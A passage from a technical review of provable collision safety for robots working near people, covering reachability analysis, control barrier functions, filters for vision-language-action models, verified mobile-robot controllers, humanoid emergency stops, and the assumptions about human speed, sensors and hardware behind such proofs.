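*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) reduces the number of variables by describing only the motion of the human's vehicle relative to the robot's, and computes the unsafe set in advance. Bansal and colleagues describe how to split some systems into smaller ones and combine the results. This method is exact for a quadcopter model with ten variables. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) used neural networks to approximate V without a grid for problems with nine and ten variables. However,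 a robot arm generally doesn't split so neatly into smaller systems, and a network's approximation comes with no guarantee of its own.

Like other worst-case methods, this one can make the robot overly cautious, which *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) acknowledges for an indoor robot. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) shrinks the set of forbidden states by detecting whether the human is leading or following and ruling out human movements that don't fit that role. This makes the robot more efficient but requires an extra assumption about how people behave.

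### Control barrier functions

An engineer who can't compute the largest safe set can settle for a smaller one that is easier to describe. A control barrier function h is a smooth function that is non-negative only at states outside the failure set. At every state where it is non-negative, the robot must also have some action available for which

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant the designer picks. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow its approach as h gets smaller. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least e^(−αt) times its initial value, so h never becomes negative.

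When the example robot brakes at a rate u and the person walks towards it at top speed,

ḣ = (v + w)(u/b − 1)

At full braking, u equals b and ḣ is zero. If the person walks more slowly, h rises. Full braking therefore keeps h from falling at any speed and any gap, so a moving robot always has an action that satisfies the condition. Once the robot has stopped, the person can still reduce h to zero by walking up to it, but the guarantee permits that contact.

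At a gap of 1.5 m and a speed of 1 m/s, h is 0.45 m. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes 2.6(u/2 − 1) ≥ −0.45, so the robot must brake at 1.65 m/s² or harder. A larger α lets it wait longer:

| α (per second) | Gap at which a robot at 1 m/s must begin to brake | Braking required at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 m | 1.65 m/s² |
| 3 | 1.92 m | 0.96 m/s² |
| 10 | 1.31 m | none |

The safe set and the guarantee are the same in all three rows. A small α makes the robot brake early and gently, while a large α lets it work at full speed until the last moment.

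The filter picks the action closest to the planner's proposal u_plan that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

For most robots, ḣ depends linearly on the action. This makes the problem a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond for a single constraint. The condition divides the possible actions with a flat boundary. The filter leaves a proposed action alone if it is on the permitted side and otherwise moves it to the nearest point on the boundary. In the example, at 1.5 m, the filter replaces a proposal to keep going with braking at 1.65 m/s², but leaves a proposal to brake at 2 m/s² unchanged.

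Aaron Ames and colleagues developed this method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) and applied it to a car's cruise control and lane keeping. Their proof works only if the filtered action varies smoothly enough with the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which it does.

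A filter that uses the value function can instead do nothing until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to the best evasive move. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that this interferes least in principle, but can make the robot jerk back and forth if the planner keeps steering it towards the edge.

### The safe set algorithm

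Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka proposed a related method, the safe set algorithm, in 2014 for robots that work near people. It uses a safety index φ, which is negative in the interior of the safe set. While φ is negative, the planner does as it likes. Once φ reaches zero, the algorithm chooses the action closest to the proposal for which

φ̇ ≤ −η

where η is a positive constant. The robot therefore has to move back into the safe set at a minimum rate. This is useful if an error has already pushed it out.

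In the example, setting φ = −h doesn't work, because the algorithm requires h to rise, and even full braking only keeps it constant if the person walks at top speed. The designer can fix this by defining h as if the brakes could slow the robot at only 1.8 m/s². This moves the edge of the safe set out from 1.05 m to 1.17 m, but full braking at the true 2 m/s² then raises h at a rate of at least 0.18 m/s for as long as the robot is moving.

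### Where the proof breaks down

All of this depends on having a valid h, and Wang and colleagues write that there is no universal formula for one. The distance to the nearest obstacle doesn't work for the example robot because it ignores speed. If h = d, then h is still positive at a gap of 0.5 m, even though a robot moving at 1 m/s can no longer stop in time. Braking doesn't appear in ḣ either, because it changes the speed at once but the gap only later. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) makes the same criticism of distance-based barriers, and adds that they interfere in states where the robot was never at risk.

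Some methods for finding h work for particular kinds of system. If the robot's equations are polynomials, a program can search for a polynomial h. A program can also simulate a known backup manoeuvre from the current state and build h from the result, which is close to checking a failsafe trajectory. The sets these methods produce are often smaller than the largest safe set, but they come with a proof.

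A neural network can learn h or V from examples, but it usually learns to satisfy the condition only at the states in its training data. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tested a learned barrier function on a simulated wheeled vehicle, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that the value function learned by DeepReach converges to the true one everywhere if the training error approaches zero. Real training stops with some error remaining, and the theorem doesn't give a safety margin for that error. A learned function can be a good guess for a verification program to check, but it isn't a certificate until it has been verified.

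Even when h is correct, a robot can leave the safe set because its controller acts in time steps. The condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer sets an action and holds it until the next step. Suppose the example robot uses α = 30 per second and updates its action 20 times a second. At 1 m/s and h = 0.08 m, the condition lets h fall at 2.4 m/s. By the next update, 50 ms later, h has dropped by 0.12 m and the robot has left the safe set. The discrete-time version of the condition fixes this by limiting h at the next step directly. However, Wang and colleagues note that the optimisation is then generally no longer a quadratic program and is harder to solve. The discrete-time version also has to account for what happens between steps.

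Finally, two valid barrier functions can conflict. Suppose the example robot is 1.5 m from a person and has to brake at 1.65 m/s² or harder, but a heavy cart is following so closely that the robot must not brake harder than 1 m/s². The robot can meet either condition, but not both. The set of states that are safe from both hazards can be smaller than the overlap of the two separate safe sets, so a designer has to compute it with both hazards included. Otherwise the filter needs a rule for when the program has no solution, and the proof doesn't cover that rule.

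### Filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Several groups have added barrier functions to such models without retraining them. These groups mostly test on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. In each of its 32 scenes, an obstacle such as a milk carton stands close to the target object or in the robot's way.

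Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, uses a separate vision-language model to identify, from the instruction and the scene, the one object that the robot is most likely to hit. AEGIS locates that object in the camera images and encloses it and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, which a barrier function keeps apart. Over 1,600 episodes with the π0.5 model, collisions fell from 82.9% to 31.1%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, probably because the unfiltered robot often knocked obstacles into its own way. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm in positions that were rare in the model's training data, and the robot may behave erratically there.

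AEGIS has a theorem proving that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both of them, but 31.1% of episodes ended in a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute this to perception errors and to collisions by the rest of the arm, which the filter doesn't guard.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* to handle moving obstacles. They found that one small attention head in π0.5 reliably focuses on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter reads this head at every step and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle, which is much faster than querying another model. In tests with obstacles moving across its path, the robot collided in 27% of episodes with their filter, compared with 71% with a filter that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it.

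They describe their h as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate, because it merges two conditions into one. But the merge is sound. If h is non-negative, there is a direction along which the two ellipsoids occupy separate stretches, so they can't overlap. The guarantee's actual gaps are that the filter uses a linear approximation of how h will change, covers only the gripper, and leaves the obstacle's own motion out of its constraint. For the example robot, leaving out the person's speed would move the edge of the safe set from 1.05 m to 0.25 m.

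*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) guards the wrist and forearm as well, using five ellipsoids, and tracks the hazard from camera images. The table compares the three filters, all on π0.5.

| Filter | Hazard | Collisions, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | still | 82.9%, 31.1% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
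| Park and colleagues | still | 82.3%, 27.4% | 56.4%, 69.3% |
| Park and colleagues | moving | 76.3%, 26.9% | 69.4%, 69.1% |
| Agarwal | still | 83.4%, 27.0% | 60.0%, 60.3% |
| Agarwal | moving | 65.6%, 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% |

The moving hazards and the definitions of a collision differ between studies, so small differences in the table mean little. Agarwal counts any episode in which the hazard shifts by more than 1 mm, even if the robot only knocked something else into it. If only direct contact counts, the collision rate for moving hazards falls from 53.9% to 13.2%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

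Agarwal also tested how much of the problem comes from perception. In one condition, where the hazard moved 30 cm, the robot using the filter collided in 22.4% of episodes. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and true motion only reduced this to 18.4%, so better cameras would fix only a small part of the problem. The filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, only approximates how each link will move, and doesn't account for the hazard's speed. If no action satisfies all the constraints, it carries out the planner's original action, which is about the worst available choice, whereas Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm.

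Agarwal calls the reduction in collisions an empirical result, and that description fits all three filters. They are well worth having, since they prevent more than half of the collisions with little or no reduction in task success. But none of them guarantees anything about the robot itself, and none of the tests involved a person. Agarwal's hazards moved at 5 cm/s, about a thirtieth of the speed the safety standards assume for someone walking.

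Another approach, which also reduces collisions without ruling them out, builds the constraint into the process by which the model generates its actions. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, report results for eight scenes in one group of SafeLIBERO tasks. On average, their method avoided collisions in 84% of episodes, against 75% for AEGIS, but in one scene the figure was only 46%, against 78% for AEGIS. Their method also took about 50% more steps.

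### Proving the plan safe instead of the planner

Nath and colleagues get a proof for a large neural planner by verifying that the robot can safely follow the path it produces, rather than verifying the planner itself. Programs that verify neural networks can handle a few hundred neurons, while a planner that generates whole paths may have millions. The path, once produced, is just a list of numbers.

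Their method works as follows:

1. Sample a path from the planner and treat it as fixed.
2. Let a very small neural network, with two layers of eight neurons in most of the tests, steer the robot along it.
3. Compute an over-approximation of where the robot could be at each of 100 time steps, for every starting state in a small region and every disturbance within a bound.
4. If all these sets avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region, store the path in a library.

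During operation, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar path in the library. As with failsafe trajectories, the proof doesn't depend on the planner, so a bad planner only makes the library take longer to fill.

In one test, a general-purpose vision-language model planned a path from an image. The small network followed the model's raw plans safely in only 16% of 50 trials, whereas the stored plans were safe from every starting state in the region. In another test, a million random simulations of a simple quadcopter produced only seven collisions, but the computed sets overlapped the obstacle straight away, showing that a collision was possible.

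A large library also keeps the robot close to what the planner chose. Suppose a fraction p of the planner's samples are close enough to a given path, and the small network can follow all of those safely. Then C samples will include at least one of them with probability at least 1 − e^(−pC). For p = 0.1, 30 samples are enough for a 95% probability.

This is a much stronger result than a lower collision rate, but it covers a simpler situation, in which the obstacles are fixed and their positions are known. Computing the sets took one to two minutes for simple vehicles and 36 minutes for a quadcopter with 12 state variables, so the robot has to do it in advance. Checking stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 s. A person can walk about 20 cm in that time, so near people the check would have to cover everywhere they could reach while the robot follows the path.

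## What can be proved for a robot that moves among people, and what if it cannot safely stop?

People can walk into a parked robot, so a proof that a mobile robot is safe must first define which collisions count as the robot's fault. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives four such definitions for wheeled robots and proves a controller correct under each.

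| Property | What the robot must do | Assumption about others | Who is at fault if they collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch an obstacle | Obstacles never move | The robot |
| Passive safety | Touch nobody while it is moving | Nobody exceeds a known top speed | Whoever ran into the stationary robot |
| Passive friendly safety | Also stop early enough that others have room to stop | Also a known reaction time and braking ability | Whoever had room to stop and didn't |
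| Passive orientation safety | While moving, touch nobody it could see when it chose its path, and stay within the area it could see | Nobody exceeds a known top speed | Whoever came from outside its field of view |

Most of the methods described so far provide passive safety. Its weakness is that the robot may stop anywhere, including just around a blind corner from someone pushing a heavy trolley. Passive friendly safety, an idea that Mitsch and colleagues take from Maček and colleagues, rules this out by adding the other party's stopping distance to the robot's. If a person walking at 1.6 m/s needs half a second to react and then slows at 2 m/s², that adds 1.44 m. The guarantee holds only if the person tries to stop, so it doesn't cover someone who walks into the robot while looking at their phone.

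Passive orientation safety suits roads, where drivers are expected to keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but it seems a poor fit for a warehouse. A person who steps in from the side can't know what the robot's sensors cover, and the robot could hit them at full speed and still satisfy the property. The robot would be "not at fault" only in the sense that the theorem doesn't cover the collision, and an injured person might well still blame it.

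### A proof about software and motion together

A robot's software makes decisions at separate moments, while its body moves continuously in between. Differential dynamic logic, developed by André Platzer, one of the paper's authors, describes both in a single model called a hybrid program. For passive safety, the program is a loop with three steps:

1. The person picks any direction and any speed up to V.
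2. The robot brakes fully, or stays put if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve. It may accelerate only if its distance from the person passes a test.
3. Both move for at most ε seconds, according to the differential equations for their motion.

The loop can repeat any number of times. The theorem has the form

start → [program] safe

The square brackets mean that the robot is safe after every possible run of the program. Angle brackets, ⟨program⟩, would mean that at least one run leads to the stated result.

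Mitsch and colleagues proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for this logic. They had to supply the main idea themselves, which is an invariant, a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that whenever the robot is moving at speed v,

gap > v²/(2b) + Vv/b

where b is its braking rate. The right-hand side is the edge of the safe set from the previous section, 1.05 m for the example robot.

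The invariant holds at the start because the robot is stationary. It also implies safety, since it keeps the gap positive while the robot moves. The remaining step is to show that no pass through the loop can break it. If the robot brakes for t seconds, the right-hand side falls by vt − bt²/2 + Vt, which is the distance the robot has covered plus the most the person could have covered. The gap can't have shrunk by more than that, so the invariant still holds.

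Curved paths are harder because their equations involve sines and cosines, which can make the arithmetic undecidable. The proof avoids solving these equations by using rates of change to show that the robot can't leave a square around its last position. KeYmaera completed 85% of the proof steps automatically, and most of the rest were simple arithmetic.

Like the earlier filters, the test works with any planner, and the theorem covers every value of V, b and ε. The arm controllers described earlier compute new reachable sets in every cycle, whereas this robot only evaluates one inequality.

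### The distance test

The robot may accelerate along a new curve only if

‖p_r − p_o‖∞ > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The left-hand side is the gap between the robot's position p_r and the person's position p_o, measured as the larger of the differences along the two axes of the floor plan. This is never more than the true distance, so it is a cautious estimate. As before, the first two terms on the right are the distances the robot and the person cover while the robot brakes.

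The last term covers the time before the robot's next decision. In ε seconds, a robot accelerating at A travels Aε²/2 + εv and the person walks εV. The robot must then brake from a higher speed, and the factor A/b accounts for the extra distance both travel during the longer braking time.

For the example robot, with ε = 0.1 s and no acceleration, the test requires 1.31 m. Mitsch and colleagues proved a variant for a robot that knows its position only approximately, which adds the position error to the required distance. An error of 5 cm brings the distance to 1.36 m, the same as the ISO formula gives. If the robot may also accelerate at 1 m/s², it needs 1.50 m.

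Another variant covers brakes that deliver only part of their rated force, for instance on a wet floor. If the floor could halve the braking force, the required distance rises from 1.31 m to 2.36 m.

The paper's list of sample distances for passive safety repeats the values for stationary obstacles, so designers should use the formula instead. For a robot and a person both moving at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a 50 ms control cycle, the list gives 0.61 m, while the formula gives 1.70 m. The error does not affect the theorem, but a robot built from the list would not be safe.

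### Proving that a safe robot gets anywhere

A robot that never moves is safe by all these definitions, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties, which state that the robot can achieve something useful.

In the simplest case, the robot drives along a straight, empty lane and has to stop in a region around a waypoint. If the region is longer than V_gε + V_g²/(2b), where V_g is the approach speed, at least one run of the program reaches it and no run overshoots it. The example robot needs a 35 cm region if it approaches at 1 m/s, but only 3 cm at 0.2 m/s.

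If at least one run succeeds, the robot can reach the waypoint, but it might still never do so. For a controller with fewer choices, they proved that every run arrives by a deadline, which allows time to reach the approach speed, cover the distance, brake and react.

The hardest case is an intersection where someone crosses the robot's path. A person who stood there forever would block the robot, so the model assumes they keep moving at some minimum speed. If that speed is 0.5 m/s and the person is 5 m from the crossing point, the robot may have to wait up to 10 s for them to get there.

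The assumption that people keep walking at a minimum speed also affects safety. The controller lets the robot keep its speed if a person walking at that minimum would clear the intersection in time. If the person stops halfway across, the robot may detect this too late to stop. The liveness theorem guarantees only that the robot can get past the intersection, so it doesn't rule out hitting the person on the way. People do stop in doorways, so a robot among them would need to keep applying the passive safety test throughout.

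### Checking the model during operation

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, generates a monitor from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. At each sample, the monitor compares the latest readings with the previous ones and checks whether the model allows the change. For example, the person must not have exceeded V, and the robot must not have chosen to accelerate when the distance test failed. If the check fails, the robot takes a failsafe action such as stopping.

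This works well against a faulty planner, because the monitor can check a decision before the robot acts on it. It is less effective against a wrong assumption about people's speed, which the monitor can detect only once someone moves faster than assumed. Suppose a person starts running toward the example robot at 3 m/s from 1.36 m away. Even if the monitor detects this at once and the robot begins to brake 0.1 s later, the person and robot collide after about 0.36 s, with the robot still moving at 0.49 m/s.

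### When standing still takes effort

All these proofs assume that a robot at rest will stay at rest. This is reasonable for an arm or a wheeled base, because the brakes hold when the power goes off, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. The induction for failsafe trajectories then fails at its first step, because a humanoid needs working motors, sensors and software even to stand still.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. At Siemens, they put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a cell with a certified light curtain, emergency stop and safety controller to find out where certification becomes impossible. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, the safety chain ends in a pair of switches that cut the power, with about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. In the humanoid's cell, it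 ends in the robot's own balancing software, for which nobody has established a failure rate.

The G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 s to come to a stable stop. If it has one foot in the air, it generally has to put that foot down first, so the safety distance has to allow for this. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time of the whole system at about 1.1 s. This rises to nearly 1.3 s if the wireless link takes the full 192 ms it is allowed, and a person can walk 2 m in that time. Stopping more abruptly isn't necessarily safer, because it can make the robot fall.

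They also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and every time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 s. This is encouraging, but with only twelve trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Computing the exact set of states from which a humanoid can stop safely is impractical, so researchers train neural networks to estimate it. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops from many points in a G1 robot's task and trained a monitor to predict which would succeed. In most of the failed stops, the robot's upper body hit its surroundings while its legs stood still. On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones as unsafe. In a simulated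 test of unfamiliar conditions, a floor with more grip cut the monitor's accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%.

With a stricter threshold, the monitor caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation, and Sun and colleagues argue that anything above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a safety integrity level used in industry. This doesn't follow, because the share of simulated states that a network classifies correctly doesn't measure how often the system fails dangerously. For a safety function in constant use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, including hardware failures. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, write that such a monitor provides no certifiable guarantee.

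*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained stopping policy and two networks that predict whether it will work. One network estimates the probability of success. The other learns a version of the Hamilton-Jacobi value function that indicates whether the robot can come to rest before it falls. The robot tries to stop only if both networks have predicted success for five control steps in a row. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, so they resist motion as it falls. In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states based on recorded human movements.

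In a separate simulated test with 16,161 stops, 797 attempts would have failed. The rule approved only 31 of these, but it also rejected 1,491 attempts that would have succeeded. The robot would therefore fall 2,288 times with the rule, compared with 797 if it always tried to stay upright. The rule is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much less dangerous than a failed stop.

On a real G1 robot, the hardest of five movements led to a fall in 28 of 30 attempts, and the easiest in 3 of 30. The researchers didn't record the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the networks' own outputs, so these trials are a weak test of the networks.

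*SafeFall* (2025) uses a network to predict unavoidable falls and a learned policy to soften the impact and protect the robot's fragile parts. The policy is designed to limit damage to the robot, so it may not protect someone standing beside it.

### A standard for robots that have to balance

The existing safety standards leave these machines out. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

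ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee draft stage by 2026. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and ones that balance on wheels. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, told a conference that the industry can't easily agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

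The ISO standard will apply only to workplaces that restrict public access, so it won't cover humanoids in homes. A second part will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs. The summary that ISO has published so far doesn't explain how a maker should show that a fall is acceptably safe.

Robot makers have found their own solutions, several of which Mint described in July 2026. Neura Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate mounts its robot's arms on a heavy wheeled base that won't tip over. Agility Robotics had robots working in a car-parts factory, but inside a plexiglass cage. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's newer model, Digit 5, watches for people and moves away, stops or sits down when one appears.

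### Could a proof cover a fall?

None of this work proves that a falling humanoid won't hurt anyone. Limits on contact energy are unlikely to help, because an 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 m releases about 700 J, more than a thousand times the 0.49 J allowed for a blunt impact on the hand. Collapsing in place reduces the area at risk, but someone within that area could still be badly hurt.

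Keeping people out of reach of a fall looks more promising. A robot that topples where it stands can reach roughly as far as its own height, plus whatever its arms add. A designer could treat everything within that distance as occupied whenever the robot is upright, and require it to sit down before anyone can enter. Sitting down would then serve as the failsafe trajectory, and a robot already on the ground has little further to fall if it loses power.

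The proof would still have to show that the robot can sit down reliably, which again depends on its balancing software. The robot would also need a lot of space. If it is 1.75 m tall and takes 2 s to sit, it has to start when a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s is still about 5 m away, not counting reaction time or outstretched arms. At a busy workstation, people would come that close so often that the robot would spend most of its shift sitting on the floor.

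## Which assumptions about people, sensors and hardware carry the proof?

Thumm and colleagues list three key assumptions behind the proof for SARA shield: the sensors locate the person with limited error and delay, no part of the body approaches the arm faster than 1.6 m/s, and the arm follows its commands closely. Most other methods need similar assumptions. If someone slightly exceeds the assumed speed, the robot stops a little late, but if the sensors miss a person altogether, it may not stop at all.

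### People who move faster than 1.6 m/s

Suppose someone lunges at the example robot at 3 m/s. The robot still travels 0.35 m before it stops, but in those 0.6 s the person covers 1.80 m instead of 0.96 m. With 5 cm for measurement error, the robot needs a gap of 2.20 m rather than 1.36 m. If the designer allowed for only 1.6 m/s, it starts its stop too late:

| Person's speed | Gap needed by a robot at 1 m/s | Robot's speed at contact if it reacts at 1.36 m | Highest safe robot speed at 1.36 m |
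|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 1.36 m | at rest | 1.00 m/s |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.60 m | 0.18 m/s | 0.85 m/s |
| 2.53 m/s | 1.92 m | 0.37 m/s | 0.69 m/s |
| 3.0 m/s | 2.20 m | 0.49 m/s | 0.58 m/s |

People can reach the third speed without running. Bohannon (1997), in *Comfortable and maximum walking speed of adults aged 20–79 years*, found average comfortable speeds of 1.27 to 1.46 m/s, depending on age and sex. When people walked as fast as they could, the averages ranged from 1.75 m/s for women in their seventies to 2.53 m/s for men in their twenties. So 1.6 m/s is a sensible limit for people walking past a robot at a comfortable pace, but it is too low for people in a hurry.

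Hands can move even faster. Garnett and colleagues asked 60 people aged 19 to 30 to reach for a target on a mock press as quickly as possible, starting from a button at either waist or shoulder height. The 95th percentile speed was 1.51 m/s from the waist, just within the 1.6 m/s limit, and 2.83 m/s from the shoulder, where more than nine in ten people exceeded the limit. Someone reaching from the lower button has to pull the hand back and turn it over first, which may explain much of the difference.

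These figures are averages over the whole reach, so the hand's peak speed was higher. But the press had no moving parts, and the researchers suggest that people may have moved more aggressively than they would near a real press.

A fast hand matters most for a robot that stops quickly. Schepp and colleagues' arm needed 0.187 s to brake on average. In that time, a hand moving at 2.83 m/s covers 0.53 m, while a proof based on 1.6 m/s allows for only 0.30 m. If a person can extend a hand about 0.7 m forward, reaching while standing still covers less than the 0.96 m that the proof allows for over the example robot's 0.6 s. But someone who walks at 1.6 m/s while reaching can move their hand 1.66 m closer in that time, and the robot then needs a gap of 2.06 m.

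Replacing 1.6 m/s with 2.83 m/s would still not make the proof cover everyone, because 2.83 m/s is the 95th percentile and one person in twenty is faster. Garnett and colleagues estimated that percentile by fitting a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so we can use their data to show that a proposed limit is too low, but not to establish one that nobody will ever exceed.

Pereira and Althoff had the same difficulty with acceleration. In their tests, people bent their elbows at up to 676 rad/s². They cite Amis and colleagues, who found an average maximum of 780 rad/s² and individual movements of up to 1,200 rad/s², which hurt the people making them. Someone who touches a hot surface might well move in a way that no volunteer would repeat for an experiment.

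### Errors that have a limit, and people the sensors miss

A proof can handle an inaccurate sensor if the designer knows how inaccurate it can be. The balls around the person's joints already allow for a position error δ. If the measurement is also up to Δ seconds old, the radius of a ball t seconds from now has to be

δ + v(t + Δ)

where v is the person's top speed. For the example robot, raising the position error from 5 cm to 20 cm increases the required gap from 1.36 m to 1.51 m. An extra delay of 0.1 s increases it to 1.62 m, because both the robot and the person keep moving during the delay. Poor sensors therefore make the robot slower or more cautious, but the guarantee survives.

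Industrial standards make similar allowances. *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test protocol from the European robot safety project COVR, includes one term for uncertainty about the person's position and another for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. The second term depends on the sensor's resolution and how the installer mounts it.

No value of δ covers a missed detection. If a camera system fails to detect someone, it reports no position for the program to draw a ball around. The program then compares the robot's reachable occupancy with an empty set, correctly finds no overlap and lets the robot continue, so the robot may drive into the person at full speed.

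Designers can guard against brief gaps in detection by having the program track where a missing person could be. If someone disappears from the camera's output, the program keeps expanding their last known region at 1.6 m/s until the sensors find them again or confirm that the region is empty. Three lost frames at 30 frames per second move the region's boundary out by only 16 cm. This doesn't help someone the system never detected.

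A low error rate per frame does not rule out long runs of misses. If a detector missed a visible person in one frame in a thousand, and the misses were independent, three in a row would occur about once a year of continuous use at 30 frames per second. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that fails to recognise someone crouching behind a trolley will probably keep failing until they stand up.

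Looking for free space is safer than looking for people. The program treats every place as occupied unless the sensors have confirmed it is empty, so a person the system can't recognise still counts as an obstacle. The same rule covers blind corners, since someone might be standing just behind a shelf. At 0.5 m from the nearest hidden spot, the example robot would have to slow to 0.30 m/s.

Safety laser scanners respond to more or less any object that is large enough. But ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines a sensor's detection capability as its ability to detect a specified test piece, so the designer still has to assume that every relevant part of a person is at least as detectable as that test piece.

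### What a failure rate does to an absolute guarantee

The proof also assumes that the safety system's hardware works. ISO 13849 grades that hardware's reliability in five performance levels, from a to e. Each level allows a range of dangerous failures per hour, which are failures that would stop a safety function from working when needed. The table applies the ranges in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, which come from the 2006 edition of the standard, to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 robots that each have one safety function and run for 6,000 hours a year.

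| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 60 to 600 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 18 to 60 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 to 18 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 to 6 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 to 0.6 |

Industrial robots have usually needed level d. An expert at the automation company KEBA explains in an interview, *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, that the old edition also required a category 3 design, in which a single fault must not disable the safety function. The new edition drops this requirement if the failure rate is low enough. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the new edition also sets a level for each safety function according to the risk, instead of requiring level d nearly everywhere.

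A dangerous failure removes the guarantee, though it can hurt someone only if they are in the robot's way before the system or a technician finds the fault. If the brakes deliver only half their rated force and a person approaches from 1.36 m away at 1.6 m/s, the example robot is still moving at 0.54 m/s when they collide.

The proof and the failure rates combine in a simple way. A collision that the proof rules out can happen only if at least one assumption has failed, so for any hour of operation

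P(collision) ≤ P(hardware fails) + P(sensors miss someone) + P(someone exceeds the speed limit) + …

with one term for each remaining assumption. Suppose the hardware term is 10⁻⁶, and about once in 1,000 hours someone rushes towards the robot at more than 1.6 m/s. The human term is then 10⁻³, a thousand times larger. Moving from level d to level e would barely change the total, while a better limit on human speed could reduce it considerably. Standards require far more precise evidence about relays than about how people move, which seems the wrong way round for a robot that works beside them.

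Engineers can only estimate the hardware figure with statistical methods, notes IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The figure also leaves out most systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, design or use of a system. If a designer enters the wrong braking rate, every robot of that model has the same fault from its first hour, and adding a second processor that uses the same rate doesn't help.

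The mistakes of a neural network that looks for people come from its training rather than from worn parts. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the section on safety-related software in the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A manufacturer therefore can't get a performance level for such a network just by measuring the computer's reliability.

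### Caution and usefulness

Raising a doubtful limit means the robot needs more clear floor before it can run at full speed. If the example robot has to allow for 3 m/s in every direction, the circle it needs grows from 5.8 to 15.2 m². In a small workshop, that could leave it at low speed for most of the day.

Pereira and Althoff explain that they left more acrobatic movements out of the data for their model because including them would have slowed the robot, and workshop rules usually forbid acrobatics anyway. They argue that legislators and standards committees should decide which movements to include. That seems right, since the decision is about how much risk workers should bear, which a proof can't settle.

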